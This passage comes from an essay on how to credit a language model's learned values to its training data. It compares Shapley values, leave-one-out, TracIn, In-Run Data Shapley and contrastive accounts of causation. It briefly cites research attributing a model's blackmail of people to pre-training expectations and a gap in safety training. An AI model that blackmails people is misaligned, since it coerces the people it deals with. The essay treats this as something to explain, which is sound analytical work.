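Every outcome table can be written as a sum of such terms in exactly one way, which is why only one rule satisfies the axioms. An item's Shapley value is the sum of α/m over all the terms that contain it, where α is the size of a term and m is the number of items in it. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut to create artificial test cases with known exact answers.

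This derivation also shows that the equal split comes from the symmetry and efficiency axioms. Nothing in the outcome table for the first term assigns half of the effect to A and half to C. Each was necessary and neither was sufficient, like the spark and the oxygen. Defenders can reply that an unequal split would need a reason, and that the table contains none because A and C play identical parts in it. This is a good argument for equal shares if shares exist, but it does not show that they do.

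### Comparison with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out effects show an engineer what deleting one group would do. A Shapley value is the average of what a group adds to datasets of every size, including some that already lack other groups. No two rows of the outcome table differ by 0.133 or 0.533, so the Shapley values don't show the effect of deleting one group.

The averaging has a clear advantage when data are redundant. Suppose the training data also included a cookery book that never made any difference to the model's honesty. The leave-one-out effects of the essays, the case histories and the cookery book would all be 0, so an investigator with only those numbers could not tell the three apart. The Shapley values would still be 0.133 for A and B and 0 for the book. If extra data never weaken the learned value, an item has a positive Shapley value exactly when adding it to some selection of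 the other data would change the result. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the same items as causes when the equations describe only the data and the result. The Shapley value can therefore be used as a graded version of that definition.

The contrast is greater for the 1,000 similar documents discussed earlier, whose leave-one-out effects add up to less than 0.0004. The documents are interchangeable and together produce a value of almost exactly 0.8, so by symmetry and efficiency each has a Shapley value of about 0.0008. Removing one document from the full set has an effect about 2,000 times smaller. But the Shapley values account for the whole 0.8, almost all of which the leave-one-out effects leave unexplained.

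Ghorbani and Zou found that the difference matters in practice. They put wrong labels on some training examples in three datasets, each used to train a different kind of model, and inspected the examples from lowest score to highest. They found the errors with the fewest inspections when they used Shapley values. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for one model, but for the other two was about as good as inspecting examples at random. This is evidence that Shapley values are better at detecting bad data, but it does little to show whether they measure causal shares, because a method can put examples in a useful order even if its scores aren't shares of anything.

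A Shapley value of 0 does not always mean that an item made no difference. For example, the strength of a value might be 0 with neither of two documents, X and Y, 0.4 with X alone, 0.8 with Y alone and 0.4 with both. Adding X first raises the strength by 0.4, while adding it after Y lowers the strength by 0.4, so X's Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. But if the actual dataset contains both documents, removing X would double the strength of the value.

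### The choice of units

The developer might reasonably count the essays and the case histories as one group of documents about honesty. There would then be two groups, both necessary, so each would get 0.4. C's share would fall from 0.533 to 0.4, although the training data, the weights and the results of every possible retraining would be unchanged.

Splitting a group can raise or lower its share. A and B get 0.267 between them as separate groups, less than the 0.4 they get as one, because each makes the other unnecessary. If the honesty had depended on having both, splitting would have raised their combined share to 0.533. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study how a data supplier could exploit this. In their example, two suppliers provide data that are useless separately, so each gets half the payment. If one divides its data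 between two accounts and all three parts are necessary, each account gets a third, so that supplier gets two-thirds. They prove that no payment scheme can give every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent suppliers from ever gaining by splitting.

Lee and colleagues found similar effects in real data. They adapted an image generator to produce the logos of four brands, using 30 images of each, and calculated each brand's share of the credit. They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, without changing any image. Google and Sprite now each had a larger total share of the credit for a generated Vodafone logo than Vodafone did. In another test, they used health records from 442 people to predict the progress of diabetes and grouped the records in seven ways, by different combinations of sex, age and body mass index. Depending on the grouping,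 the most valuable age group was the young, the middle-aged or the old.

They solve this by calculating a Shapley value for each example and defining a group's value as the sum of its examples' values. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies versions of the four axioms for groups and keeps a group's value the same however the other data are grouped. With this method, young people were the most valuable group every time.

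This works well if there is a natural smallest unit, such as a patient. Text has no such unit. It can be divided into documents, paragraphs or sentences, and training software may cut documents up and pack the pieces into sequences of fixed length. Burnat and Davidson call the size of the unit a designer's choice. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) choose a different unit from Lee and colleagues. In *From Points to Coalitions*, they divide a dataset into clusters of similar examples, calculate Shapley values for the clusters, and then pass each cluster's credit down to smaller clusters.

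For payment, the choice of units is often easy, because they can be the people who own the data. For causation, a defender can say that every share is relative to a stated division of the data, just as every speed is relative to a frame of reference. C's share is 0.533 when the data is divided into three groups and 0.4 when it is divided into two, and both statements are true. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that there is a single fact about how much of the honesty came from the dialogues.

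### Copies and similar documents

Suppose that any one of k interchangeable documents could produce the honesty in combination with C. C gets the credit unless it comes before all k documents, which happens in one of every k + 1 orders. Its share is therefore 0.8k/(k + 1), and the documents split the remaining 0.8/(k + 1).

| Number of documents (k) | Share of C | Share of all k documents together | Share of each document |
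|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.009 |

With nine documents, their combined share is only a tenth of the value. But the model's honesty still depends on having at least one of them, just as it did when there was only one. Adding more teaching of the same kind has reduced the total credit for that kind of teaching. This is odd as an account of where the honesty came from, but it makes more sense as a price, since buyers usually pay less for something plentiful.

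Copying a whole dataset causes a different problem. In *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) consider someone who trains a model on a dataset and a full copy of it. For a common type of training, the copy changes nothing, but symmetry gives it half of the total credit. Zheng and colleagues point out that a company could claim half of the money owed to the original creators without adding any information.

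Burnat and Davidson reply that copies should count as a single item. Their method groups copies and close variants into clusters, using evidence such as similarity scores or records of origin. It then keeps a standard version of each cluster and calculates Shapley values for the clusters. In tests with artificial data, a supplier who submitted duplicates and near-duplicates under several names was paid 1.74 times what an honest supplier would have received under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with clusters.

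This is persuasive for exact copies. In the example with nine documents, C's share would go back to 0.4 if all nine were copies of one text. Essays and case histories that teach the same lesson are harder to group. If the similarity threshold puts A and B in one cluster, C gets 0.4, and otherwise it gets 0.533. Someone has to choose the threshold, and Burnat and Davidson report that its effect reversed between kinds of data because the similarity scores for those kinds have different scales.

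Other defenders accept that an item's share depends on the rest of the data. Ghorbani and Zou call this dependence "reasonable and desirable". But a year later, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou tried to reduce it in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020), because a seller and a buyer with different datasets could calculate very different values for the same item. Their distributional Shapley value is an item's expected Shapley value in a dataset of a given size whose other items are drawn at random from a larger population. They prove that similar items get similar values if the model's performance responds smoothly to changes in the data.

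In the report's example, A's share is 0.4 in a dataset without B and 0.133 in a dataset with it. If B appeared in half of the datasets the developer might have collected, the average would be 0.267. That average measures what essays of this kind tend to contribute, but not what they contributed to this particular model, whose training data included B.

### Datasets that nobody would use

The Shapley value gives the same total weight to every dataset size, as Ghorbani, Kim and Zou point out. With 1,000 documents, a tenth of the weight falls on what a document would add to fewer than 100 others. Redundant documents get most of their credit from these small datasets. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the role of large datasets further by stopping early in each ordering of the documents.

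Training on very small datasets may be harmless for a simple classifier, but a language model trained on a handful of documents would not be able to write, let alone be honest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that language models produce meaningful results only after training on enough data, and that this makes some entries in the formula hard to define. They propose padding small datasets to a minimum size with uninformative examples, such as ones with randomly shuffled labels.

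The running example avoids the problem by keeping the ordinary text in every dataset and giving it no share, which was also a choice. If the developer instead counts the ordinary text as a fourth item, and the honesty is 0 without it, the ordinary text and C get 0.333 each, and A and B get 0.067 each. C's share falls from 0.533 to 0.333 because the developer now counts text that was already in every dataset.

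Defenders can justify the small datasets by saying that redundancy hides what a document can do, so to find out what the essays can teach, we have to look at a model trained without the case histories. This is reasonable, and the Halpern–Pearl definition uses contingencies in a similar way. However, that definition uses a contingency only to decide whether the essays were a cause at all. The Shapley value is an average over contingencies, so their number and weight affect the answer. A later method, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids the hypothetical datasets by dividing the effect of each update in one actual run.

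### Other weights

Rules that satisfy every axiom except efficiency are called semivalues. Each is a weighted average of what an item adds to sets of other items, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest set. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives every set the same weight. In the example, each group can join four sets of other groups: one empty, two with one member and one with two members.

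| Number of other groups present | Average effect of A | Average effect of C | Leave-one-out weight | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Banzhaf values are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. A semivalue can give A any number from 0 to 0.4, depending on how much weight it puts on sets with one member. The choice of weights does not change the outcome table.

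Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value because it is less sensitive to noise. They calculated data values for CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the seed and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, where 1 would mean that every run produced the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. They also proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in the outcome table before two clearly different items swap ranks. This makes it better for ranking data when outcomes are noisy, but it is no reason to think that the essays really contributed 0.2 rather than 0.133.

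The Banzhaf value does not solve the problems of units and copies either. The combined value of A and B is 0.4 whether they count as two groups or one, which is an improvement, but C's value still falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when A and B merge. Nine interchangeable documents have a combined Banzhaf value of only about 0.014, compared with a combined Shapley value of 0.08.

A defender of shares has a good reason to keep efficiency. The three Banzhaf values add up to 1.0, but the strength of the honesty is only 0.8, so they cannot all be parts of it. Wang and Jia say that the numbers do not have to add up because many applications use only the ranking of the data, and because a model's performance is often not directly related to money. Neither reason applies to someone who wants to divide up the learned value itself. The existence of other semivalues is therefore a weaker objection to the Shapley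 view than the choice of units is.

### Taking the order into account

Zheng and colleagues keep efficiency and replace symmetry. In their asymmetric Data Shapley, an investigator sorts the data into ordered classes, such as original data followed by copies, or this year's data followed by next year's. The average then includes only orders in which every member of an earlier class comes before every member of a later one. The members of each class together receive exactly what the class adds to the classes before it.

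This solves the problem of the duplicated dataset, since the copies come last and add nothing. It also seems well suited to language models, which developers train in stages. If the developer trains on the documents in A and B before the dialogues in C, only two of the six orders remain. C completes the combination in both, so A and B get 0 and C gets 0.8. If the dialogues came first instead, A and B would get 0.4 each and C would get nothing. If B consisted of rewritten versions of A, the investigator could put A and C in the first class and B in the second, and then A and C would get 0.4 each and B would get nothing.

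For payment, there may be good reasons to favour whoever came first, since a creator has a better claim to the content than someone who copied it. But as an account of causes, the method gives too much credit to whichever necessary item arrives last. The dialogues could not have made the model honest without the documents, whichever came first. Zheng and colleagues have the investigator supply the order of the classes rather than discover it from the outcome table, so two people who choose different classes can get different shares from the same table.

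### Different tables with the same shares

For several years, some researchers found that the examples with the highest Shapley values made a much better training set than a random selection, while others found no advantage. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explained that the results differed because the Shapley calculation turns a large outcome table into one number per item, and many different tables produce the same numbers.

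In their example, three organisations each hold data for training a shared model. In one case, each has a different third of the data the model needs. In the other, the first two have the same two-thirds, and the third organisation has the rest. Every organisation has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But in the first case every pair of organisations can produce an equally good model, while in the second the first two together produce a worse model than either of the other pairs.

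Two different tables of honesty rates can also have the same Shapley values. A table without interactions, in which A always adds 0.133, B 0.133 and C 0.533, has the same Shapley values as the developer's model. If the developer removed A and B, the honesty rate would fall to 0.533 according to this table and to 0 according to the real one. Someone who knew only the shares could not predict the effect of removing A and B.

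Wang and colleagues proved that for any set of Shapley values and any two different selections of data, the values fit one outcome table in which the first selection is better and another in which the second is better. Without further assumptions about the table, a test based on Shapley values alone therefore cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing. They extended the result to other semivalues, including leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

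They also identified cases in which the Shapley value works well. One is a dataset that mixes good and bad examples, where replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. In their experiments with simple classifiers, when all the labels were correct, choosing the examples with the highest values was slightly better than random selection at best, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, the chosen sets were about as good as the best of 50,000 random ones, and sometimes better.

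Another favourable case is a table in which each item has a fixed weight and the outcome never falls as the total weight rises. The running example fits this description if A and B each have a weight of 1 and C has a weight of 2, because the model is honest whenever the total is at least 3. Choosing the two groups with the highest Shapley values gives C and either A or B, which is enough to make the model honest. Choosing by leave-one-out might instead give C and the cookery book.

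Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, defend the Shapley value against the more pessimistic reading of these results. They accept that it cannot work for arbitrary tables but point out that the tables produced by machine learning are not arbitrary. They attribute the problem to measures such as overall accuracy, which combine many different tasks. Two training examples may have the same Shapley value whether they help with the same task or with different ones, but the second example is largely redundant only if they help with the same task.

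Their solution is to calculate separate Shapley values for each test item. They assume that no training example sometimes makes the answer to an item right and sometimes makes it wrong, and they found few exceptions in their experiments. Under this assumption, they prove that the sum of the Shapley values in a set of training data is a good guide to whether a model trained on that set will get the item right. They then combine the values across items, giving less and less credit for further help with an item that the chosen data already cover. This method selected better training data than the usual one of taking the examples with the highest overall values.

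Tian and colleagues did not study learned values, but an honesty rate is also an average over many situations. One document might make a model honest about its mistakes and another about its sources. A single share of the overall rate for each document would not show which did which, but separate shares for each situation could. These shares would still depend on the choice of units and on how many similar documents were in the training data.

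## The view that causes lie in the actual course of training

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values compare the developer's model with models that nobody trained. Another approach is to look at the run that took place. Suppose the essays in A and the dialogues in C had already made the model honest before training reached the first case history in B. On this view, A and C caused the honesty and B did not, even though B would have done just as well if A had been absent.

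### Production and dependence

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall argues that people use the word "cause" for two different relations. One is dependence, as in Lewis's theory, and the other is production, in which one event helps to bring another about. The two usually occur together, so the difference is easy to miss.

An event can cause an effect that does not depend on it. This happens in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the effect before a backup can, as when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. The exact breaking might still depend on Suzy's throw, since without it the bottle would have broken a moment later or in a slightly different way. Hall removes even this dependence with an example suggested by the philosopher Steve Yablo. Billy's rock carries a computer that would correct for any change in Suzy's throw and break the bottle at the same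 instant and in the same way. The computer never has to intervene, and Suzy's throw is still a cause even though it makes no difference to when or how the bottle breaks.

A similar situation arises when a developer keeps writing new dialogues until the honesty rate reaches 0.8. If any one dialogue had been missing, the developer would have written another, so the honesty did not depend on any single one. But training on those dialogues produced the updates that changed the weights.

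An effect can also depend on something that did not produce it. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depended on Billy, although he was hundreds of miles away and had no physical effect on her flight. A data filter can play the same role. If it kept out a fraud manual that would have destroyed the model's honesty, the honesty depended on the filter even though the filter did not change any of the model's weights.

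Hall thinks that omissions, too, can be causes only in the sense of dependence. This affects the 2026 claim by Kutasov and colleagues that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for blackmail. The gap is training that did not happen, and missing data produce no updates, so someone who counts only production as causation would have to reject the claim or reword it.

Hall considers production more central than dependence, because people call Suzy's throw a cause without hesitation but disagree about Billy's escort. He keeps both, partly because dependence matters for explanations and decisions. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, instead proposes a single underlying causal reality that people discuss at two levels. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of production. Hall calls his own analysis speculative, and Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of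 the main accounts of causation, including those based on physical processes, fully explains it in other terms.

Even so, Hall's description is specific enough to apply to training. He holds that production depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening nearby. Suzy's throw caused the breaking because the same throw would clearly have caused it if Billy had stayed at home. Suppose the developer used A, then C, then B. With the same seed and settings, the run up to the end of C is identical to a shorter run that used only A and C. In the shorter run, the honesty depended on both A and C, so they produced it in the full run too. B came too late to produce it, unless B's updates destroyed the honesty and then rebuilt it. A and B have the same pattern in the outcome table, so we could tell them apart only with a log of the run.

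Hall also takes production to be transitive, so whatever produces a cause of an event also helps to produce the event. This counts too much of the training data as a cause, because even the cookery book changes the weights from which later updates start. Investigators need some way to measure how much each update contributed to the value.

### The effect of one update

Let m(θ) be the strength of the value in a model with weights θ. An example zᵢ in the batch at step t changes the weights by −ηₜ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ), which is its term in the update formula. If the step is small, its effect on the value is approximately

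−ηₜ ∇m(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ),

where ∇m(θₜ) is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the value fastest. The dot multiplies the two lists of slopes weight by weight and adds up the results. The effect is positive if the example pushes the weights in a direction that strengthens the value. This is a first-order approximation, which treats m as a straight line over the length of one step. A rate counted from sampled responses is awkward to use here, so an investigator would normally choose something smoother for m, such as the probability that the model gives to honest answers.

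Adding up an example's effects over all the steps that used it gives a record of how much it contributed during the run. For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight θ, which is the strength of the value and starts at 0. The model trains on one essay and then one case history. Each has the loss ½(1 − θ)² and the step size is 0.5, so each update moves θ half of the remaining distance to 1. The essay moves θ from 0 to 0.5, and the case history moves it from 0.5 to 0.75.

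| Document | Ledger for this run | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (used first) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Case history (used second) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The two documents are interchangeable, so the other two methods give them equal credit. The ledger gives the essay twice as much credit as the other document because the essay came first, when there was more to learn. Like the Shapley values, the ledger's credits add up to the whole 0.75.

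### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a ledger of this kind. Its ideal form assumes that each update uses only one example. An example's score is the total fall in the loss on a chosen test item over the updates that used that example, and the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in that loss during training.

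*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption of one example per update unrealistic, because training that way would be far too slow. With larger batches, Garima and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to divide the exact change in loss among the examples. The first-order approximation avoids this problem because it is a sum with one term per example. On a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the approximate change at each step correlated with the actual change at 0.978.

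They also argued that their approach handles duplicates better than removing examples does. TracIn compares the model at the end of training with the model at the beginning, so it assigns influence to each copy that contributed to the change.

The practical version of TracIn follows the training run less closely. Calculating every effect at every step would mean replaying all of training, so Garima and colleagues used a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and calculated what each example would have done at each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. When Garima and colleagues used the method to find wrongly labelled photographs, they picked out more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned those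 classes at different times.

A more basic problem for the production view is that the checkpoint formula can give a score to an example that was never in the training data, as Garima and colleagues point out. Such a score can't be a record of what the example did. They describe the checkpoint version as "in a sense" an improvement because it ignores the order of the data in one particular run, but someone who holds the production view would count that as a loss.

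### Following an early change through later updates

The ledger records how much the value changed when the model processed each example. It misses changes to the weights that affect the value only later. If the developer uses A before C, the essays leave the honesty rate at 0, but they change the weights in a way that lets the dialogues raise it.

Unrolled differentiation follows such changes to the end of the run. It asks how the final weights would respond if an example's factor wᵢ in the update formula were slightly larger. Let rₜ be the response of the weights at step t. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a rule for calculating it one step at a time, which in this notation is

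rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ).

The last term is the example's direct effect on the weights, and it appears only at steps that use the example. The first term carries the earlier response forward. In that term, I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the response unchanged, and Hₜ contains the curvature of the batch's loss, which is how the loss's slopes change when the weights change. An early change can therefore grow, shrink or change direction as training continues. The dot product of ∇m with the response at the end of training gives the effect on the value.

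In the toy model, the essay produces a response of 0.5 at the first step. The curvature is 1, so the second step multiplies that response by 1 − 0.5, leaving 0.25. The case history produces a response of 0.25 at the second step, which is the last, so its response doesn't change. These responses equal the leave-one-out effects. The essay loses half its credit because the case history would have moved the weight further if the essay had moved it less.

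Unrolled differentiation therefore uses the details of the actual run to answer a question about dependence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe it as an attribution method for a single run with all the random choices held fixed. They say it tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but takes more computation, and they prove that influence functions approximate it after long enough training. It suits an engineer who wants to predict the effect of a small change to the data. For someone who wants to know which data produced the value, it brings back the problem of the backup, because it reduces the essays' credit for work that the case histories would have done in their absence. The ledger, in turn, leaves out what the essays did to prepare the model for the dialogues.

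### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, combine the ledger with the Shapley value. They treat each update as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The value of a group of examples is how much the loss on a test item would have fallen if the update, starting from the actual weights at that step, had used only that group. They give each example its Shapley value in each game and add these values over the run to get its score. By the efficiency axiom, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the loss.

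With the first-order approximation, the result is the TracIn formula. Effects in a batch then simply add up, so there is nothing for the Shapley value to divide. The second-order version includes an interaction. For a test item z′, the score of example zᵢ at step t is

ηₜ ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ) − (ηₜ²/2) ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ) · H′ₜ Σⱼ ∇ℓ(zⱼ; θₜ),

where H′ₜ is the curvature of the loss on z′ and the sum runs over the whole batch. The second part is large when other examples in the batch push the weights in a similar direction, so similar examples reduce one another's scores.

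For example, suppose the toy model processes two copies of the essay in a single batch, and the test item has the same loss, ½(1 − θ)². Together the copies move the weight from 0 to 1, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0. The first-order formula gives each copy 0.5, for a total of 1, twice the actual fall. The second-order formula subtracts 0.25 from each, which leaves the correct total of 0.5.

This method treats copies as interacting only when they are in the same batch. If they are in separate batches, the first copy gets most of the credit, as the essay did in the table. Each step also starts from weights that the full dataset produced. Leaving the essay out of the game at one step does not change the starting point of the next, so the scores contain no information about what a model trained without the essay would have been like.

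Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Calculating first-order scores added almost nothing to the training time, while calculating second-order scores roughly doubled it. For random parts of batches, the first-order estimate of the change in loss was generally within 10% of the true change, and the second-order estimate was within 4%, after the researchers excluded the most extreme 20% of errors.

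In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tracked which parts of the Pile helped GPT-2 predict a mathematical text. Scientific papers contributed by far the most relative to their number. General web pages helped during the first few training steps, then hurt, and finally had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text helps early because it teaches basic grammar and common knowledge. This change over time supports the idea that the same kind of document can have different effects at different points in training. A method that examines only the finished model would not detect the change.

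In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote texts that resembled three training passages to varying degrees. One was a story about a violinist who discovers jazz, loosely inspired by an encyclopedia article about a band. For texts this loosely related, the original passage ranked on average about 142nd out of roughly 320,000 by second-order score, 292nd by influence function and nearly 21,000th by a plain word search. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that authors may deserve payment even when a model's output does not resemble their work. However, GPT-2 did not write the story. The ranks show that the passage helped GPT-2 predict the story more than most other passages did, but even a highly ranked passage may have contributed very little.

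They also scored a sample of the Pile and found that about 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. When they removed these texts and retrained GPT-2, it needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same loss on test data. Removing texts with negative influence-function scores worked slightly less well. This is good evidence that a record of one run can help plan another, but it doesn't show that the scores are shares, and neither does Ghorbani and Zou's search for wrong labels.

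Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, which rescales each update and mixes in gradients from earlier steps. Their formulas work only for plain gradient descent, so they calculated the scores as if training had used that. The scores therefore also describe updates slightly different from the ones that changed the weights. This may do little harm when the aim is to find bad data, but it weakens the main attraction of the production view, which is that it is about what really happened.

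### The order of the data

An update's effect depends on what the model has already learned, so the ledger depends on the order of the data. Suppose the developer trains the model on one group at a time, tests it after each, and finds that the result depends only on which groups the model has already processed. If the order is C, A, B, the honesty appears after A, so A gets 0.8 and the others get 0. If the order is A, C, B, the honesty appears after C, so C gets 0.8 and the others get 0.

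The six orders in the earlier table are now six possible histories of a single run. The Shapley value averages over them, while the ledger uses only the one that occurred. Mixing the groups together gives still other answers. Suppose, ignoring B, that the honesty rate is 0.8 × a × c, where a and c are the fractions of A and C that the model has processed. If the developer finishes A before starting C, all the credit goes to C. If the two alternate in very small steps, each gets 0.4. The ledger's result can therefore depend on a shuffle that nobody thought about.

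Defenders of the production view reply that a history should depend on the order of events. If Billy had thrown first, he would have broken the bottle, but that is no reason to doubt that Suzy broke it. Wang and colleagues similarly see an advantage in their scores applying to one particular model, because that is the model people will use. They say the usual Shapley values instead measure an average contribution to the learning process.

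The reply works well for A and B, which are substitutes. If the model trained on the essays first, it learned the value from them, and the case histories added little. In a run with the opposite order, it learned the value from the case histories. These two claims don't contradict each other, because they are about different runs with different histories.

The ledger works less well for A and C. Both groups were necessary in either order, and whichever came first prepared the weights for the other. Since production is transitive, both helped to produce the honesty each time. But the ledger assigns the entire 0.8 to the group that came second, which shows when the honesty appeared, not how much each group contributed. A detailed history can therefore be a good guide to which data produced a value without showing how much each part contributed. It also cannot show by itself that essays of this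 kind generally make models honest, because in another order they might have had no effect.

### When the model helps to make its own training data

In the cases discussed so far, what the model learned from earlier data did not affect the later data. In reinforcement learning it does, because when learning changes the model's outputs, it also changes the data the model learns from next. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes such a feedback loop.

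*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to test what effect an early item had when a model generates its own later training data. One replays the same later data to a model that did not learn from the item. The other lets that model generate new data. With a fixed dataset, both tests give the same answer, but in this kind of run their answers can differ.

Rege chooses the second and defines it as follows. The investigator keeps everything up to and including the item as it was, but reduces or removes the item's effect on the weights. Training then continues, with the altered model helping to determine its own later data. The item's influence is the difference this makes to the final model, averaged over the possible ways training could continue. Rege attributes this influence to one occurrence of an item rather than to its content, because the same text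 can have different effects at different times in training.

The influence is the sum of the average effect with the later data held fixed and the effect of changing which data follow. Suppose an early lesson directly lowers a model's honesty rate by 0.05. It also makes the model more likely to admit mistakes in its outputs, which graders reward, so the chance that the next batch contains such admissions rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A batch that contains them raises the honesty rate by 0.3. The lesson's effect is −0.05 if the same later data are replayed, but −0.05 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.3 = +0.07 if the data can change. Rege proves that a reversal like this can occur even in a very simple learner that makes only two choices.

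This is a serious problem for a ledger of updates, which would record a loss of 0.05 for the lesson and, if the admissions appeared, a gain of 0.3 for them. A defender of production can trace the chain further back, from the admissions to the lesson that made them more likely. But there was a 20% chance of getting the admissions anyway, and we cannot tell from the log whether they would have appeared without the lesson. Rerunning the training without the lesson, using the same random numbers, would give one answer, whereas Rege's average over futures measures something different, namely what the lesson tended to do from that point on.

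Rege also proves that replaying old data is not generally enough to find this average. Even someone who knew the result of replaying every possible future, and how likely each future originally was, would not know how a change in the model alters those likelihoods. An investigator can calculate the average from records if the model affects later data only through its own choices, the investigator knows the probabilities of those choices and the update rule, and the original model could have made every choice that the altered one might make. The calculation fails if the model also changes the questions people ask it in some unknown way.

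For the simple learner, the gap between the two approaches shrinks with the square of the step size, provided that no choice has a probability close to 0 or 1. Developers train language models with small steps, but these models give almost every possible response a probability close to 0, so this result does not establish that replay would be accurate for them.

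## The view that the answer depends on the comparison

In the last example, an early lesson lowered the model's honesty rate by 0.05 if the later training data stayed the same, and raised it by 0.07 if the data could change. Rege prefers the second comparison, but both are correct, because each number is the difference between the actual run and one alternative. On a contrastive view of causation, there is no further fact about which number is the lesson's real effect, because a question about causes is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative.

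### Rather than what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists three versions of this view. One adds an alternative to the effect, so that c causes e rather than e*, and another adds an alternative to the cause. The third, from Jonathan Schaffer (2005), adds both, so a full causal claim has the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (Montminy and Russo 2015) rejects Schaffer's view, but explains that on it the claim is true, roughly, if e* would have happened had c* happened. "The dialogues caused the honesty" is then short for "the dialogues rather than C* caused an honesty rate of V rather than V*", where C* is whatever would have taken the dialogues' place.

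In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer describes a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" sends it slowly to the station and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive. Whether the setting caused them to arrive depends on which other setting it is compared with. Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused them to arrive, but setting it to local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

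The dialogues in group C are like the local setting. They raise the rate by 0.8 compared with deleting them. But suppose the developer would have used a second set of dialogues if the first had been unavailable, and that the second set, combined with the essays or the case histories, would have produced a rate of 0.5. Compared with that replacement, the dialogues raise the rate by only 0.3. If we call a model honest when its rate is at least 0.4, the model would have been honest with either set, so using these dialogues rather than the second set made it more honest but did not cause it to be honest.

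Shapley shares also change with the comparison. Suppose the second set would have produced nothing without the essays or the case histories. If it replaces C whenever C is absent, the shares of A, B and C change from 0.133, 0.133 and 0.533 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. They still add up to 0.8, but C now has the smallest share instead of the largest, although the developer's model and its training data have not changed.

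Causation can depend on the comparison without being a matter of opinion. If two people specify the same alternative, the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is the same for both. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, attacks the idea that there is an objective fact about whether two events stand in the causal relation, but he is rejecting the assumption that there is only one such relation and does not dispute objectivity.

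The view also allows missing training to count as a cause, which someone who counts only production as causation would have to reject. Schaffer borrows an example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, in which a peasant blames a famine on drought while the World Food Authority blames the government's failure to build up food reserves. Kutasov and colleagues similarly explain blackmail by citing both expectations from pre-training and a gap in safety training. Someone who selects pre-training text might compare the actual model with one that had learned different stories, while someone who designs safety training might compare it with one that had learned the same stories and then received better safety training. Both comparisons could show a large effect, and the two explanations would be compatible.

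The comparison also matters in chains of causes. In an example that Montminy and Russo discuss, a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger just before he detonates a bomb, so he presses the button with his left. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, but it seems wrong to say that the bite caused the explosion. According to Schaffer, the alternative to the left-handed press changes along the chain, from pressing with the right finger in the first claim to walking away in the second.

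The same thing can happen with training data. Suppose a publisher withdraws its essays on honesty, so the developer trains a model on case histories instead, and the model learns honesty. The withdrawal caused the developer to use case histories rather than essays, and using case histories rather than nothing caused the honesty. By Lewis's rule about chains, the withdrawal is therefore a cause of the honesty. On the contrastive view, the withdrawal is not a cause of the honesty, at least compared with no withdrawal, because the model would have learned honesty just as well from the essays.

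### Seven comparisons for one essay

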